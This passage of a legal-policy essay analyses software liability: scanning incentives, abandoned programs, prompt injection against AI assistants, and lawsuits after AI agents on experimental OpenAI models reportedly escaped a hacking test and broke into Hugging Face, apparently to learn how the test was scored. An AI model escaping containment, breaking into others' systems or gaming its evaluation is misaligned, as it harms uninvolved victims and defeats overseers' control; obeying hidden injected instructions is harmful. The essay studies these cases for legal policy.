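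The negligence result depends on courts forgiving reasonable delays in repair. If juries treated every postponed repair as proof of carelessness, the firm would expect to lose $480,000 after scanning, and its advantage over a firm that never scanned would shrink to $40,000. A scan that cost $40,000 would eliminate that advantage. A safe harbour could protect a firm that had scanned its code and repaired flaws in a published order of priority. Lawmakers could also keep scan results out of court, but victims would then lose the best evidence against a firm that had ignored an obvious danger.

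CISA's directive shows another way to prevent the problem. An agency's deadline can start when its own scan records a flaw, which ought to discourage scanning. But CISA had already required agencies to send it their scan data automatically, so it can see when one of them scans less. Sistany argues that any duty based on a firm's knowledge needs an independent record of this kind, and that none exists for software makers. An auditor, a certification scheme or a term in a government contract could supply one. Sistany also offers a testable prediction that firms will find fewer flaws if a law imposes duties on known flaws without such a record.

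European law mostly avoids discouraging makers from looking for flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting deadlines start when a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, so finding one internally triggers no report. A maker can therefore keep quiet about a flaw until somebody exploits it, at least before the Act's duties to test and repair begin in December 2027. Liability under the Product Liability Directive doesn't depend on what the maker knew, and the only defects excused are those that nobody could have discovered. AI narrows this excuse, since a flaw that a commercially available scanner can find is discoverable. Courts will have to decide whether the excuse still applies if only a restricted model could have found the flaw.

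### Old software without support

Much old software was safe mainly because it was not worth an expert's time to attack. AI removes that protection, and scanning before release cannot help a program released 15 years ago. Sistany thinks this is the largest part of the problem.

Liability can do little to secure abandoned programs. The maker may have closed, and Europe's new liability rules do not cover programs already on sale. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report attacks that exploit a flaw in such programs, but not to fix the flaw. Even a maker that still exists has no reason to return to a product that earns nothing. Suppose 1,000 clinics still use an abandoned program, and a $100,000 patch would save each of them $300 of expected harm. The patch would prevent $300,000 of expected harm in total, but no clinic will pay for it alone. A law could require makers to offer paid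 support for longer, or to hand over the code to someone who will. AI should make the second option cheaper by helping new maintainers repair code they did not write.

Otherwise the duty falls on the organisations that keep running the program, and their most useful precaution may be to disconnect it from the internet. CISA's directive gives an agency more time to fix a flaw on a system that attackers cannot reach from the internet, and a court could allow a clinic more time for the same reason.

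### Products that hidden instructions can mislead

Products that use AI models have a weakness that nobody knows how to fix completely. A model processes its owner's instructions and other people's text in the same way, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a message or a web page. Developers can only make this less likely. Attackers already use such instructions against software that connects AI models to other tools. This kind of software accounts for half of the more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software that Google tracked in 2026, according to Markovic.

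The weakness of models to hidden instructions fits poorly into Dempsey's plan, which sorts flaws by how easy they are to find and fix, because this one is easy to discover but cannot be ruled out. The European defense for undiscoverable defects would not help the maker, because the whole industry knows of the problem. A court would have to ask whether the maker had limited the damage, for instance by restricting what the model could reach.

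Suppose the booking firm adds an AI assistant that reads guests' messages and can open any customer's records. The assistant earns the firm an extra $150,000 a year in profit but creates a 2% yearly chance of an $18 million breach, whatever care the firm takes. The firm launches it because its own expected loss is $40,000 a year, although the expected harm to everyone is $360,000. A negligence rule based only on how carefully the firm built the assistant would not stop the launch, but strict liability would.

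The firm could also choose a better design, in which the assistant can open only the booking of the guest who is writing. A breach might then do $500,000 of harm, for an expected cost of $10,000 a year, and the assistant would be worth launching even if the restriction halved the extra profit. A negligence court could reach the same result by treating the unrestricted access as careless, but only if the victim's lawyer thought to argue it.

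## Liability when an AI agent is the attacker

Victims of hacking can almost never sue the attacker, but when the attacker is an AI agent that a company was running, they can try to sue that company, which can usually pay damages.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that month that the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets.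 Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

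Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, but tested them without the protections it builds into its released products and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

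Bonta alleges that AI developers have a duty to build and test their models safely, and that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. This is a legal version of the economic argument about external harm, and the duty covers strangers as well as OpenAI's customers.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. He also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, $3.5 million if it counted 700 agents, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

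None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face, since OpenAI took no money from it. The court order probably matters more than the penalty, because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

The deception claim has the same weakness as the SEC's case against SolarWinds, since companies could respond by publishing less. The nuisance claim depends on what OpenAI did, and courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker.

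OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is partly true, since Anthropic has disclosed that its models entered outside organisations' systems during tests. But a problem is easier to foresee when the whole industry knows about it, which helps California's case.

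Nonprofits have sued as well. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September. To have the right to sue, it had to show an injury of its own, so it cited dozens of hours its staff had diverted to briefings about the attack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In November four other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

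LASST's founder said it went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. Since the attack, OpenAI has added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A victim that works with an AI developer may prefer cooperation to a lawsuit, so a law that only victims can enforce may go unenforced.

### Why existing law fits poorly

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would commit a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But liability under the Act depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

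Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way round this in *AI Gone Rogue*. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They think it could apply to a company that disables a capable model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet. But the provision still requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless.

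Their precedents do not remove that difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote update that caused unintended damage to a car. Morris and Porsche both meant their code to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI apparently meant to keep its agents contained. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when the intruder is an AI system. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

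LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted on their own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

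The section removes one defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of its case. LASST must show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its complaint alleges that on 5 July OpenAI took offline a system the agents had compromised, then resumed the tests two days later. That is good evidence of carelessness, but OpenAI could have known that agents had misused an internal system without knowing that they would enter someone else's. OpenAI can still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that others share the blame.

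Negligence requires no intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests it may fit better because OpenAI deliberately turned off safeguards and the harm fell on an uninvolved company. Courts hesitate to make a software maker pay for a stranger's crime, but here the defendant's own system did the damage. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that harm becomes easier to foresee as incidents accumulate. After the 2026 disclosures, no leading AI developer could plausibly claim that such harm was unforeseeable.

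The remaining obstacle is establishing a duty to strangers. Hugging Face probably lost mainly staff time and the cost of repairs, so the economic loss rule would probably block its claim. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model does something close to serious human wrongdoing. This would cover a break-in but leave the rule in place for ordinary errors.

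Ramakrishnan would also add the malfunction doctrine from product law. It lets a plaintiff use the failure itself as evidence of a defect without identifying the cause. This would help plaintiffs in cases involving AI agents, because even the developers often cannot explain why an agent did what it did.

Product liability law fits this kind of attack poorly because it was built around products that injure their buyers or users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. Europe's new directive would not help either, since it covers only products on the market and only harm to individuals.

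### Whose act it is

Another approach is to treat whatever an AI agent does as the act of the company that deployed it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, written before the Hugging Face attack, argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that the airline later refused to honour, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Schneier's main point is that companies would have a reason to replace employees with AI if they had to answer for their employees' mistakes but not for their AI's.

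Schneier's examples involve agents that deal with the public in a company's name. A hacking agent is a harder case because employers are normally liable only for what employees do in the course of their work, and OpenAI would argue that the break-in lay outside the task it had set. But an employee who breaks into an office to finish an assigned job faster is arguably still working for the employer, and the agents were trying to complete their assigned test.

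An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and would make the deployer liable for everything its AI did, regardless of fault. Where the law requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. Under this proposal, OpenAI would be liable as though it had hacked Hugging Face itself. LASST's complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", which might be evidence of intent.

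Using an AI agent's reasoning as proof of intent would encourage companies to keep less of it, much as a duty based on known flaws discourages firms from looking for them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, has recommended that Congress require agents' reasoning to be preserved. A rule that relied on the AI's intent would need such a requirement.

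Strict liability does not require proof of intent. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in the same legal category as blasting. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off fits that category well, because few companies do it and it is dangerous even when they are careful. Strict liability would also make a developer count strangers' losses when it decides how many such tests to run. Everyday use of AI agents fits the category poorly because it is so common.

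### The administration's position and the bills

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to the Bloomberg report *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. One advantage of this approach is that agencies don't have to write rules that the next generation of models may make obsolete. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations.

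But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, because hacking laws may require proof of an intent that an AI cannot have. Legal experts in Eastland's report doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. They note that few precedents establish who pays for the damage an agent causes or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

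Victims also have to know that an attack happened. Anthropic has reported that its models entered organisations' systems, and two of the first three organisations it reported had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. In October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

Four proposals in Congress would change the law, but none had passed by early December 2026. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the Senate in 2025. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy followed in October 2026 with a bill to hold operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had described the plan as liability for reckless design and deployment.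 Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
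| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Injury, property damage, emotional distress, financial and reputational harm | Reasonable care in design and warnings, plus strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by agents | Recklessness |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm that agents cause to third parties | Easier claims than today |
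| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Models' unintended actions against third parties | Lack of intent no defence |

The AI LEAD Act would remove several barriers that have protected software makers. It would cover financial harm, require no contract between the victim and the developer, and invalidate terms that unreasonably limit liability. A deployer would pay if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the developer could not pay.

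Yet the Act might not have helped Hugging Face. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design must show that a better design was available when the developer sold or distributed the system, and OpenAI was still testing its models. The Act's list of those who may sue includes attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies.

The Hawley–Murphy bill seems a better fit for the attack, because it addresses hacking and its recklessness standard does not require that anyone intended the break-in. But a developer that was merely careless would pay nothing. The two drafts protect third parties most directly, and a victim like Hugging Face would gain most from the SAFE AI Act if its final text did not require proof of carelessness.

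### Sharing the loss with the owner of the flawed software

None of these proposals, as described, covers cases where the software that the agent entered was badly secured. Suppose a travel agency tells an AI agent to find cheap rooms, and the agent gets into a booking firm's customer records through a flaw in the firm's search box. The agency could have limited what the agent was allowed to do. The AI developer could have trained the model not to break in and monitored its behavior across all users. The booking firm could have fixed the flaw, which would also have stopped criminals from using it.

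Under Schneier's rule, the agency would pay. It could then try to recover the money from the AI developer, but their contract might limit the amount to a year's fees. The agency's own insurance policy might also exclude AI. Under the AI LEAD Act, the agency would normally pay nothing, because using an agent as its developer intended is not misuse. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the agency would pay only if it had been reckless.

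If the AI developer paid for the whole loss, the booking firm would have less reason to fix its software. Suppose identifiable AI agents cause a quarter of the breaches the firm can expect, and criminals cause the rest. The table shows how much the firm would spend on security each year if the law already made it pay for all the harm from criminals' breaches, and how much it would spend if, as today, it bore only its own $2 million.

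| Who pays when an AI agent breaks in | Firm pays for all harm from criminals' breaches | Firm bears only its own loss from criminals' breaches |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, as in other breaches | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| The AI developer pays for everything | $210,000 | $37,000 |
| The AI developer, but the firm pays 40% if it spent less than $250,000 | $250,000 | $78,000 |

So full payment by the AI developer weakens the firm's incentive only slightly, because the firm still has to keep out criminals. If AI companies' agents caused only 1% of breaches, a firm that paid for all other breaches would cut its spending by about $1,500. If liability persuaded AI developers to stop all attacks by their agents, $210,000 would be the right amount for the firm to spend.

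Shared fault, under which a court divides the loss between careless parties, restores the incentive where the firm already pays for criminals' breaches. Any share above about 6% would be enough, because the firm avoids that share by taking due care. In the last column, the firm still spends less than $250,000, but more than it does today, because it now risks paying for some of its guests' losses.

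However, dividing the loss can weaken the AI developer's incentive to contain its agents. Containment is valuable because one precaution protects every possible target. Suppose containment would cost a developer $1 million a year and prevent $1.5 million of expected harm across many firms. If those firms were careless and had to bear 40% of the loss, the developer would expect to pay only $900,000 for the harm, so it would not contain the agents.

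How a court classifies the agent's act may determine whether the AI company and the victim share the loss. Traditionally, a burglar cannot pay less because the victim left a window open. If the law treated the agent's break-in as the company's own deliberate act, the company might likewise owe the full amount, however weak the victim's security was. If the law treated it as an accident caused by poor containment, ordinary shared-fault rules would apply.

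Liability for the July attack would be hard to divide. According to Boone, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. A court could hardly blame Hugging Face for failing to fix an unknown flaw, but it might ask how the credentials had leaked. The agents had first escaped through a flaw in another company's program, so OpenAI could in theory seek money from that program's maker, subject to the terms of its licence.

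The AI LEAD Act's rule on joint fault covers only the AI developer and the deployer. It would make them "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that a victim can collect the whole sum from either, but it would also limit each one's liability to the portion of the harm it caused. Courts would have to decide which was meant. State law would presumably still determine how much of the loss falls on the owner of the flawed software.

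A penalty paid to the state avoids the conflict between these incentives. If an AI developer had to pay the government for all the harm its agents did, while the owners of the software the agents entered remained responsible for their own losses and their users', both sides would have a reason to take care. California's lawsuit partly works this way, since the penalties would go to the public and not to Hugging Face. But a penalty of $2,500 per violation does not depend on the harm done, and the people whose data the agents reached would receive none of the money.
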